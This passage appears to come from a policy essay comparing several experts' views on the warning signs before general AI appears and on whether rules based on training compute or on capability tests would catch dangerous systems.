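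Only Byrnes and Knoche address rules of this kind directly. For the others, the table's last column is inferred from their arguments.

| View | Likely warning | Effect of rules based on training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard | Visible progress on several research problems | Mostly cover systems that aren't generally intelligent |
| Byrnes | Two years at most, perhaps none | Miss the most dangerous system |
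| Knoche | Uneven progress, with superhuman coders before agents with lasting memory | Still cover training, but perhaps not later use |
| Patel | Automation of common tasks, possibly followed by a much faster change | Cover current models, but not necessarily an efficient successor |
| Forethought | Growing automation of AI research, then acceleration | Identify the companies, but not the moment of acceleration |

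Knoche thinks training a general intelligence would take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer card can supply. Training at that minimum would fall below the EU threshold, since a thousand cards running for a year would do about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, less than a third of the limit. His case for compute rules therefore depends on the real requirement being well above his minimum. He also accepts that a finished model might run on a single gaming card, in which case controls on training would do little once somebody had stolen or published the parameters.

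In Forethought's scenario, the leading company would already be over the threshold, so it could discover an efficient learning method in its existing data centre without triggering any new limit. Regulators would need to know how much of the company's research was being done by AI systems and how fast that research was moving. Clark describes a statement that comes closer to addressing automated research. In it, about 1,300 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

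Byrnes worries that campaigns against large language models could help researchers working on a more dangerous alternative, since those researchers can say they don't like language models either. He wants people to work on the safety of brain-like systems before they look useful, because there may be little time afterwards.

Regulators could also base rules on what a model can do. A good test could detect dangerous abilities in a model like Astra, however much data or computation went into it. But such tests suit models that don't change after training. A system that learned as quickly as a person could fail a hacking test and then teach itself the missing skill within weeks.
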